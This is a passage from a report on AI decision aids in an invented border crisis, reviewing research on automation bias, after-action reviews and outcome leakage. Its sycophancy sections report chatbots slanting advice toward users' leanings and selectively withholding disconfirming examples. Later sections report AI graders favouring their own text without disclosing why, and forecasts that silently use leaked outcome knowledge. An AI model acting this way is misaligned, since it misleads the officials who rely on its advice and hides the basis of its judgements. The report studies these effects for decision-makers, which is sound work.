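0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

The chance is 50 per cent if *p* is 0.5 and 26 per cent if *p* is 0.2. The games cannot supply *p*, because it depends on politics in Dostan's capital. At best they supply the 0.9, which is itself a guess generated by the model.

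The staff can test how much the result depends on the players by changing one thing at a time. The figures below are invented.

| Who plays Dostan | Games in which Dostan accepts |
|---|---|
| Model A, which also plays Marenia and acts as umpire | 18 of 20 |
| Model B | 6 of 20 |
| Model C | 11 of 20 |
| Model A, with the number of stranded workers in its briefing | 4 of 20 |

Payne's alliance scenario provides an example of this dependence. The game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes and ended after 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a military base and ended after 19. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each result comes from a single game, so some of the difference may be chance.

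With the original briefing, the three models in Marenia's test produced 35 acceptances in 60 games, an average of 58 per cent. Like the earlier 90 per cent, this figure is not a probability, because adding a fourth model would change it and Dostan's cabinet cannot be treated as a random draw from the available models. The average would deserve more trust if the same set-up had a record of good calibration, but no such record exists for cases like the ford.

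Games between people have a similar weakness. A third article in War on the Rocks points out that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to control for, that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait, and that even a well-funded programme could not play enough games to cover every variable. Models make it easy to play many variations, so they are useful for looking for unexpected outcomes.

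The two games in which Dostan refused are therefore worth more to Marenia than the other 18, because they give the staff something to check without the model, namely how many Dostani workers are in the country and whether they could get home. The Dostan desk can judge whether the reply is plausible, the labour ministry can count work permits, and the staff can rewrite the option so that workers have two days to leave before the crossings close. These steps would be the same if the reply had come up in ten games instead of two. Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues at RAND take a similar approach in *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*. They explain that they built their prototype simulation of nuclear crises to flag strategies with a hidden risk of escalation, not to identify good ones.

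The absence of a bad outcome is weaker evidence. If model A had never mentioned the workers, closing the crossings would have succeeded in all twenty games, and the workers would still have been stranded. Before the games begin, the staff should therefore ask people who know Dostan to write down the replies they fear most, then have the model playing Dostan give each one at least once. In the prime minister's brief, they can then replace the 90 per cent figure with a warning she can act on: "Dostan may refuse if its workers are trapped, and we have not yet confirmed how many there are."

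## How advice changes the judgement of the person who takes it

By evening, the aid has helped to produce a briefing, a forecast, a table of options and a warning about stranded workers for Marenia's prime minister. Whether these improve her decision depends on how she and her staff use them. People gain from an aid if they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. If they follow all of it, they can do no better than the aid would alone.

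Psychologists study this with a three-step experiment. A person makes a first judgement alone, sees some advice, and then makes a final judgement. When the judgement is a number, the weight of advice measures how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

Suppose the head of the Dostan desk puts the chance of the brigade crossing the river at 20 per cent. The aid's forecast is 5 per cent, and he settles on 11. The weight he gave the advice is (11 − 20) ÷ (5 − 20) = 0.6, so he moved 60 per cent of the way to the aid's forecast. A weight of 0 means he ignored the aid, and 1 means he adopted its figure. The measure becomes erratic when the two forecasts start close together. If the aid's forecast had been 19 per cent and he had ended at 17, the weight would be 3.

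A weight of 0.6 on the aid's estimate may be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the official and the aid usually are. If the two err independently and without bias, the best weight is 2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8 when the official's errors are typically twice as large as the aid's, and 0.5 when they are equally accurate. Marenia therefore needs a record of both the official's and the aid's accuracy before it can tell anyone to trust the aid more or less.

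Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in a game where 69 participants forecast things like applications to a city grant programme. The average weight was 0.38 for advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. A second method, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, produced 0.65 for the city's system and 0.55 for each of the other two. The same answers therefore ranked the city's system last under the first method and first under the second, but the margins of error are too wide for either ranking to be reliable.

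When both AI recommendations appeared together, participants gave their own forecast about a third of the weight and split the rest between the two recommendations. An official who consults the ministry's decision aid and then asks a private chatbot for a second opinion may do the same. If both systems relied on the same news story, the official would be giving about two-thirds of the weight to a single source.

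### Friend or enemy

For yes-or-no judgements, researchers count how often people switch their answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from features such as wing shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

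People switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds that included advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion (rejecting a system's advice when it is right) among complete beginners and automation bias among people who know just enough to feel confident. These rates are weak evidence for either, because they combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones.

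People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The skilled group also paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested, switching about 20 per cent of the time for the well-tested system and 16 per cent for the other, while the unskilled group switched about equally often for both. This is a problem for a ministry because officials working outside their speciality use an aid most and may be the least likely to heed a warning that it is unproven.

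In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
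| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Automation bias, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The article's descriptive tables give overall switching rates of 14 and 23 per cent, so the ratio between the groups is more reliable than either level. The two rates for automation bias differ because one covers all rounds and the other covers only those with wrong advice, which were about half the total. The higher figures are more useful for a ministry. When the AI was wrong, about one in six young members of the public and one in twelve cadets abandoned a correct answer.

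The aversion figures are harder to interpret. If correct advice also came in about half the rounds, a rate of 45 per cent of all rounds means that people failed to switch after nine out of ten correct recommendations. Distrust alone cannot explain so many, and the count probably includes people whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The figures therefore do not show that aversion is five times as common as automation bias. Aversion can be just as deadly, though, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

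Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but they do not claim to have proved it. The academy teaches its students about AI, but it also selects them, and those in the study volunteered for a small amount of course credit. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing would produce, so many of them had little reason to defend a first answer. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which suggests neither fully explains it. The public sample also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots were common, whereas the cadets answered in 2025.

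The experiment's task was very different from the prime minister's. A guide to wing shapes can settle whether an aircraft is friendly, but she has no such guide to Dostan's intentions. The cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded anything in a crisis. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. Marenia's staff would make such an error if they didn't order new images of the camp because the aid had flagged nothing unusual.

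Automation bias could also be worse with a more reliable aid. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. People who use an aid that has been right for six months may have had little practice at catching its errors.

### Advice that agrees with the user

Unlike the advice in the aircraft experiments, a chatbot's advice often depends on what the person already thinks, because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to support what the user already seems to believe or want. If the prime minister types that she is leaning towards closing the crossings, the chatbot may mostly give her reasons to close them.

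*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether discussing a decision with a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Each of the 1,500 participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much to give a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or discussed the task for a few minutes with a chatbot whose opening prompt included their leaning. In a third condition, the researchers instructed the chatbot to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

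The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat and about 0.81 apart with one (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely choices vary). With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without a chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

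Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and made allowance for its flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made answers somewhat more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, perhaps because they knew what to discount. But convergence is not always an improvement, because the interior minister and the trade minister could each move towards the other's position and agree on a bad plan.

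Other researchers have found harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that eleven AI models approved of users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Participants who used a flattering AI were less willing to repair the relationship, but rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

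The two results are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one instructed not to flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary AI with no AI. An ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice and still worse than a frank chatbot. The subject may matter too. A border shooting in which each side blames the other is more like a quarrel than an investment, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more damage in disputes between groups.

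Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe how a decision aid could mislead without stating anything false. Their participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. A sycophantic AI chose examples that fitted each participant's guess, so participants never saw examples that would have disproved it. With a standard GPT model, participants' average confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds. Similarly, an aid could show Marenia's prime minister five accurate cases in which a border closure ended a dispute and omit the ten in which it failed.

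People can allow for an adviser's sycophancy only if they notice it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users were unlikely to do so. This finding fits poorly with Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation, although people might discount what chatbots say in general without recognising any particular piece of flattery.

Sometimes advice has no measurable effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much money to give to charity after advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice, and the three groups gave similar amounts. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 all 20 times. A model's strong leaning in tests like those of the nuclear benchmark therefore does not prove that officials who talk to it will move the same way.

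### A leader whose staff already agree

None of these experiments included a staff. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) raises the problem of sycophancy in military decision aids, but he argues the point without testing it. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* notice (2025) reports that he recommends better design and training, and that the Dutch army is developing its own chatbot, DefGPT, to help its operators in wartime.

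Suppose everyone in the prime minister's office knows that she wants to close the crossings. Five advisers each ask the aid to assess "the prime minister's preferred option". At the rate Conlon and Schwardmann measured, an answer with eight considerations would have about five in favour and three against. Each adviser shortens the answer to a paragraph and drops the objections that seem least welcome. She receives five favourable notes that look like independent opinions, although they all came from one model answering the same slanted question.

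Conlon and Schwardmann's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and could discount what it said. The prime minister cannot do the same, because the notes carry her advisers' names and she does not know a chatbot was involved. The reassuring result of 0.22 standard deviations therefore probably does not apply to her.

It might carry over if she used the aid herself. Three objections out of eight are more than she would hear from a staff that raises none, and a chatbot can object without risking its job. The aid's value to an isolated leader depends on whether its objections reach her, which is more likely if she reads the full answer.

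### Aids that sometimes decline to advise

Instead of giving weak advice, an aid could decline to give any. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, giving a first answer to each before seeing the AI's response. One group always received advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then counted how often people accepted the AI's recommendations on the last two decisions, when both groups received them.

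Among people who rated themselves highly on financial skill, acceptance rose from 38 per cent with the AI that always advised to 53 per cent with the one that sometimes declined to. Among everyone else, it fell from 73 to 68 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The advice was always sound and the researchers withheld it at random, so the rise was not due to better advice.

The AI's silences seem to have kept self-rated experts from accepting its corrections less often over time. When they had started with a wrong answer, experts whose AI always gave advice accepted its correction 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Among those whose AI sometimes withheld advice, the rate rose from 61 to 67 per cent. This second group also reported less mental effort, and Wolczynski and colleagues argue that judging one recommendation after another wears experts down. But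 they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the effect's 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

The design also complicates the comparison, because in cases where one group received no advice, the other was advised to choose a different option that was no better than the first. Some experts may have tired of pointless corrections rather than of advice itself, although the researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements explained the result. The experts were also identified only by how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted.

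For Marenia, the experiment supports having the aid decline to give a forecast when, say, no image of the camp is less than 48 hours old. The head of the Dostan desk might then take the forecasts it does give more seriously. A newly posted officer may need more than the words "No advice available", such as a note of what is missing and whom to call. Greater acceptance helps only if the remaining advice is good. It always was in the experiment, but a ministry would have to check the advice from its own aid.

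### Time pressure and the group

In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants had less time and saw less of the aircraft. They relied slightly more on both kinds of adviser, changing their answers more often by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4 points after human advice. Because the researchers changed both conditions at once, the separate effect of time pressure is unknown.

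A cabinet in a crisis has more than a few seconds to consider an aid's advice, and using the aid may even slow its decision. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered them an AI assistant that proposed military action and predicted the consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room before trusting it.

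That delay can be useful if it gives people time to question a plan, or dangerous if the other side acts first. If Marenia's ministers are going to ask how the aid works, they should ask before a crisis, which is why Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training leaders on the tools in advance.

The workshop's participants thought that an AI could either break up groupthink, the tendency of a close group to converge on one view, or make it worse. The AI might suggest an option that no one had dared to mention. But if the group believes the AI knows everything, people may hesitate to contradict it. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A junior analyst who doubted the AI's 5 per cent forecast would then have to disagree with the ministers who had accepted it as well as with the AI.

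The ministry that owns the aid could also gain influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded departments to build the most capable systems, which in Washington would favour the Pentagon over the State Department. If Marenia's defence ministry built the only aid, the cabinet might hear more about battalions than about joint inquiries, even if no one intended it. These are experts' judgements about an invented case. The workshop participants did not make decisions with and without a working system, so the workshop suggests what to test but does not show how often these effects occur.

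### Four practices and the evidence for them

Officials can write down their own view before they read the aid's. Nearly all the experiments above used this order, but none compared it with the reverse, so they do not show that it leads to better decisions. This order does give the ministry the numbers it needs to calculate the weight of advice, and it preserves an opinion that the aid has not influenced. The official should keep that opinion out of the prompt, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had no basis for choosing which way to slant its answers until people told it their leaning.

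A ministry should give users the aid's record on similar questions instead of general assurances about its reliability. For example, it could tell them, "On 60 past questions about troop movements, this aid had a Brier score of 0.12 and the desk had a score of 0.15." Trained users can respond to information about testing, since the cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing. Across the 9,000 people in the larger study, the description raised switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points. The label was no guide to accuracy in either experiment, because the researchers made both advisers wrong equally often.

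Users should have to check AI advice independently, because having the means to check it does not always stop them from following wrong advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, but the matched public still followed wrong AI advice 18 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

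Small obstacles also discourage people from seeking advice. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice, 51 per cent obtained it with a four-character code and 25 per cent with a ten-character code, although the tasks changed along with the codes. On a busy evening, people are likely to skip an optional check that takes an extra ten minutes. Marenia could require a named analyst to confirm the key facts from a source the aid did not use, such as a call to the border guard, before the forecast goes to the prime minister.

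Planners may benefit from asking an AI adviser for the case against their preferred plan. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their first leaning when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments opposed it. This is a correlation, but the weaker effect of the extra-sycophantic chatbot is consistent with it. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts also considered criticizing a preferred plan one of the better uses of an AI adviser. These studies did not test the practice on a cabinet, and a model that will argue any side on request can produce objections that sound stronger than they are.

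Marenia's staff can reduce that risk by having two officers give the aid the same facts in separate conversations, one claiming to favour closing the crossings and the other to oppose it. If an argument appears in only one of the answers, the aid may have included or omitted it to please the user. The staff can check those arguments first and give the prime minister the sound ones, whichever option they support.

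## Judging a past decision with AI help

Suppose Marenia's prime minister closed the crossings after her staff estimated a 70 per cent chance that Dostan would accept a joint inquiry within two weeks. Dostan refused, and the brigade stayed. Some weeks later, a review team must judge whether closing the crossings was a bad decision or a reasonable one that turned out badly. The reviewers already know the outcome, which makes it harder to judge fairly, with or without AI.

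### How knowing the result distorts a review

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence presenting one of the endings as true. Among English-speaking students, the uninformed group gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that ending from 21 to 38 per cent. Across this and three other stories, reporting an ending raised its estimated chance by an average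 of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had. A reviewer who knows that Dostan refused may likewise find the cable about seasonal workers obviously important, even though it arrived among fifty others that evening.

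Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they did not know it, the average rise was still 9.2 points. He also describes a related study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened.

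Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but writing down a forecast beforehand takes little effort and means no one has to rely on memory.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result even when the odds are known. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 per cent of patients. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. They knew the same risk as the physician,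 so the death was no evidence about the quality of his thinking. When asked, students in these studies said that results should not count. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

In Marenia's review, hindsight bias would make Dostan's refusal look more likely than it was. Outcome bias would make the closure look worse even to reviewers who estimated the odds correctly.

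| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The staff counts the Dostani workers and gives them two days to leave. Dostan accepts the inquiry | The staff takes the same care. Dostan refuses because of a cabinet quarrel that nobody in Marenia could have known about |
| **Bad decision** | Nobody asks about the workers. They happen to be at home for a holiday, and Dostan accepts | Nobody asks about the workers. The closure strands them, and Dostan refuses |

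Commissions of inquiry rarely examine policies that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey note, so they would probably miss the lucky case at the bottom left. Marenia's staff would then repeat the mistake at the next closure, when the workers might not be on holiday.

A bad result is legitimate evidence of a bad decision when reviewers do not know what the decision-maker knew. If the prime minister's office kept no papers, several thousand stranded workers would be a good reason to suspect that nobody had asked about them. Once a record shows what she knew and considered, the result is no further evidence of whether that one decision was sound.

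### The order of a review

The staff should fix the record before anyone knows the result, ideally on the evening of the decision.

| Part of the record | In the border incident |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The patrol log, both maps and the August notice, in the versions available that evening |
| Known gaps | No confirmed number of Dostani workers |
| Forecasts | A 70 per cent chance that Dostan accepts an inquiry within two weeks of a closure |
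| Options rejected | Returning the sergeant, the river survey and the battalion, with the reason for rejecting each |
| Advice received | The embassy's objections; the aid's full answers, with the prompts and the model's version |
| Choice | What the prime minister decided, when, and how she weighed escalation risk against flexibility |

Reviewers then rebuild the timeline, noting when someone wrote each item and when it reached the person deciding. Suppose the embassy sent a warning about the workers at three in the afternoon, the prime minister decided at six, and her office opened the cable at nine. A reviewer who saw only the time of writing would conclude that she had ignored it. This step would also expose the kind of outdated record that Baker blames for the Minab strike.

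The timeline should come from original documents, because a later summary can reveal the outcome without stating it. The best measurement of this effect comes from medicine. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, had four language models diagnose 1,053 emergency patients by choosing among 50 groups of conditions. The models were right 25.4 per cent of the time with a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived, 39.7 per cent with a summary that another model had written from later notes, and 45.3 per cent with the history in the hospital's discharge report. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gaps unchanged. A writer who knows the diagnosis may select the symptoms that fit it, though some of the gap may arise because the arrival records lacked the patient's own account of the illness. Similarly, an official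 who writes up the border crisis a month later will probably mention the workers in the first paragraph.

Next, reviewers judge the process and write down their verdict before they consider the result. They ask whether the staff looked for the right evidence, whether the odds were reasonable, and whether the list of options was wide enough. Ideally they do not know the outcome, which is possible for a minor dispute if they come from another department. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a paper on auditing medical AI, describes a separate check that uses later evidence to look for fabrication but not to score the quality of the decisions. Similarly, in Marenia, one official who knows what happened could confirm that the record is genuine, while a panel without that knowledge gives the verdict.

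The team waits until then to compare the result with the forecast and ask what to change. Sometimes nothing needs to change, and a ministry that rewrites its procedures after every surprise may be reacting mostly to luck. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who concluded from the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor that governments have to accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it.

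### Tests of AI in after-action reviews

AI is best suited to the clerical parts of this procedure, such as collecting documents, sorting them by time and checking whether required steps took place. The strongest evidence comes from emergency calls in Nashville, where staff could review only about 3 per cent of calls by hand because each review took an average of 11.5 minutes. Chen, An and colleagues (2025), in *LogiDebrief*, worked with the call centre to turn its manuals into 2,215 requirements, each with the conditions under which it applies. For example, the requirement to tell a caller not to raise a bitten limb applies only to snake bites. A language model answers small questions about the transcript, and conventional software combines the answers into a review form.

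The system helped review 1,701 real calls, in under 30 seconds each. In a comparison with the centre's own reviewers, the version built on GPT-4o scored 94 out of 100 for completing whole forms correctly. GPT-4o on its own scored 11. Giving it extracts from the manuals and worked examples added 48 points, and breaking the review into small questions added the other 35. But those questions concern procedure, such as whether the call-taker confirmed the address. Marenia's review team could use a similar system to check whether anyone consulted a lawyer or dated the maps, but not to judge whether a 30 per cent risk of refusal was worth taking.

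Military tests provide less evidence. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had language models write evaluation reports on simulated battles for a Chinese defence-electronics company. Each report took about one to five minutes. With the best model, splitting the work into steps raised the human graders' marks for one kind of report from 6.1 to 7.9 out of 10. Only three people graded the reports, layout counted for a fifth of the mark, and no officers wrote reports for comparison.

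Other military projects are further from being tested. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Swedish company Saab planned to release an AI-assisted platform for reviewing training exercises by mid-2026. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes the US Army loading more than 1,600 databases, whose contents include after-action reviews, into an AI tool. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI in a diplomatic after-action review.

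In the last step, deciding what to change, an AI reviewer can base a bad rule on an unlucky outcome. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 11 models and 256 invented office tasks. Each task had two tools, one that had worked in 80 to 93 per cent of past runs and one that had worked in 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted run, an agent sensibly chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given the full record, chose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time after reading the lesson, and 0.4 per cent of the time after reading an irrelevant note.

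The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably suggest a continuing fault. The effect also varied between models, and five, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, showed little or none. Adding an instruction to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the overall rate to 7.5 per cent. A different instruction, worded the same way after successes and failures, allowed the answer that nothing needed to change and lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent. An AI might draw a lesson such as "never close the crossings" from Marenia's failure, so the review team should tell it that "change nothing" is an acceptable answer.

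### A model as a yardstick

A review team can also use a model to see how another adviser might have handled the same evidence. The team gives the model the record as it stood at six o'clock that evening, without the result, and asks for options, the odds of each succeeding, and reasons. The team repeats the request many times, as in a test for leanings.

Suppose 45 of 100 runs recommend returning the sergeant, 40 recommend closing the crossings and 15 recommend the survey. The average estimate of the chance that a closure would bring Dostan to an inquiry is 55 per cent, compared with the staff's 70. In 62 runs, the output includes the question of how many Dostanis work in Marenia. The last figure is probably the most useful to the reviewers. It suggests that someone with the same papers could have thought to ask that question, and the reviewers can find out whether anyone did.

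Even if most runs had recommended closure, that would not vindicate the prime minister. The model and her staff may have learned the same mistaken idea of how pressure works from the same histories. The staff also compiled the record, so any fact they overlooked is missing from the model's evidence too. And if the ministry's decision aid runs on the same model, the review is comparing the model's output with its own earlier advice.

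Disagreement with the model doesn't show that she decided badly, either. She may have known things that were never recorded, such as how Dostan's foreign minister sounded on the phone. She may also have cared more than the model did about keeping her options open, and that choice was hers to make. Reviewers should ask the people who were there about each difference.

### When the model already knows the ending

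All this assumes no outcome leakage, meaning that the model has no information about what happened. A model trained after the crisis may have Dostan's refusal in its training data, and one with web access can look it up. Its low estimate for the closure would then make the staff look careless, when the estimate only reflected the known outcome.

Telling a model to ignore later events does not solve the problem of hindsight. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. Without instructions to ignore later knowledge, the models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of that gap overall, but only 33 per cent in politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much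 about famous political events.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek's training data ran to about the end of that period, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204, although the two models did about equally well on events that neither could have read about. Reading a model's explanation would not have exposed the leak. When the models were told to reason step by step and ignore later knowledge, about 98 per cent of their explanations did not mention later events, but their forecasts still benefited from information about those events.

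The prompt can also reveal the ending if someone leaves it in the file. Evidence is mixed on whether this biases a model's judgment. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described short everyday situations to recent models, told them what happened next, and asked them to estimate the odds from the situation alone. In four set-ups using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the ending did not raise its estimated odds. However, Nakayashiki cites an earlier study in which language models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. A border shooting is more like a legal case than an everyday anecdote, so the team should remove the ending from the file.

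The most reliable way to keep hindsight out of the review is to use a model trained only on text from before the decision. Such a model may be weaker than current ones, and a commercial supplier may have withdrawn it by the time of the review. A ministry can prepare by keeping a copy of a model with downloadable weights and running it offline. Better still, staff can question the model on the night of the decision and seal its answers until the review.

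Disguising the case is easier but less secure. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a paper on AI in financial markets, describes tests of "blindfolded" models that cannot see asset names or dates. For Marenia, the team could rename both countries and move the crisis to another decade. But a model may still recognise the case from the ford, the flood that moved the border and the captured sergeant, and changing those details would change the problem. The hospital study by Zhu and colleagues gives reason for caution, since removing the names of diagnoses did not narrow the gap.

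A ministry can test whether a model is generally a good standard for judging past decisions by trying it on crises that happened after its training data ended, though there will be few of these for a new model. For older cases, the ministry can first check whether the model recalls the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses this method on company results. High recall was a sign that knowledge of the outcome had leaked into the forecast, and this pattern broke down for events after the training date.

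When leakage is unavoidable, comparing two answers from the same model may still be informative. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) examines why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021, using models whose training data certainly covered it. The models played people with different life histories, and the analysis focuses on the differences between their forecasts, on the assumption that leakage affects every character equally. Marenia's reviewers could run the yardstick with and without the August notice of Dostan's exercise. Leakage might distort both sets of odds, but the difference between them would suggest how much the notice mattered. This works only if the notice does not itself prompt the model to recall the outcome.

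### AI graders and good writing

*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes how AI graders tend to prefer their own writing to that of people and other models. Epstein cites research that found a stronger preference in models that were better at recognising their own text. An AI asked to compare the staff's original plan with one it wrote itself could therefore mark down the staff's plan because a diplomat wrote it.

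AI graders also respond to polish. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists biases towards longer answers, rich formatting and even fake references, some of which affect human graders too. It also describes graders that overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is correct, which is close to outcome bias. A grader could therefore score a well-formatted page with a bad argument above a hurried cable with a sound one, and its explanation may not reveal why. In *The Silent Judge*, labels stating who wrote an answer and when changed the marks, but the graders' explanations often didn't mention them.

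*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that models resisted all the tested biases better when they reasoned before answering. The team can reduce the remaining bias by using a grader from a different developer, removing names and dates, giving both plans the same format and a similar length, and grading them in both orders. It should also test the grader on a well-written plan with a serious flaw, and not let it grade the staff if it misses the flaw. Epstein advises wargame umpires to record the reason for every ruling and to state how many rulings each conclusion rests on, and the same advice applies here.

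### One failure and twenty decisions

If the staff's 70 per cent was accurate, a closure like Marenia's would fail three times in ten. One refusal is therefore weak evidence against the estimate. Suppose the reviewers think it equally likely that the staff is accurate or overconfident, with a true success rate of 50 per cent in the second case. After one failure, the probability that the staff is overconfident rises from 50 per cent to

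0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, or about 63 per cent.

That may justify looking at more decisions, but it is not grounds for blaming anyone. Now suppose the ministry finds 20 decisions to which the staff gave 70 per cent odds. It should expect about 14 successes. If the odds were right and the decisions were independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would be

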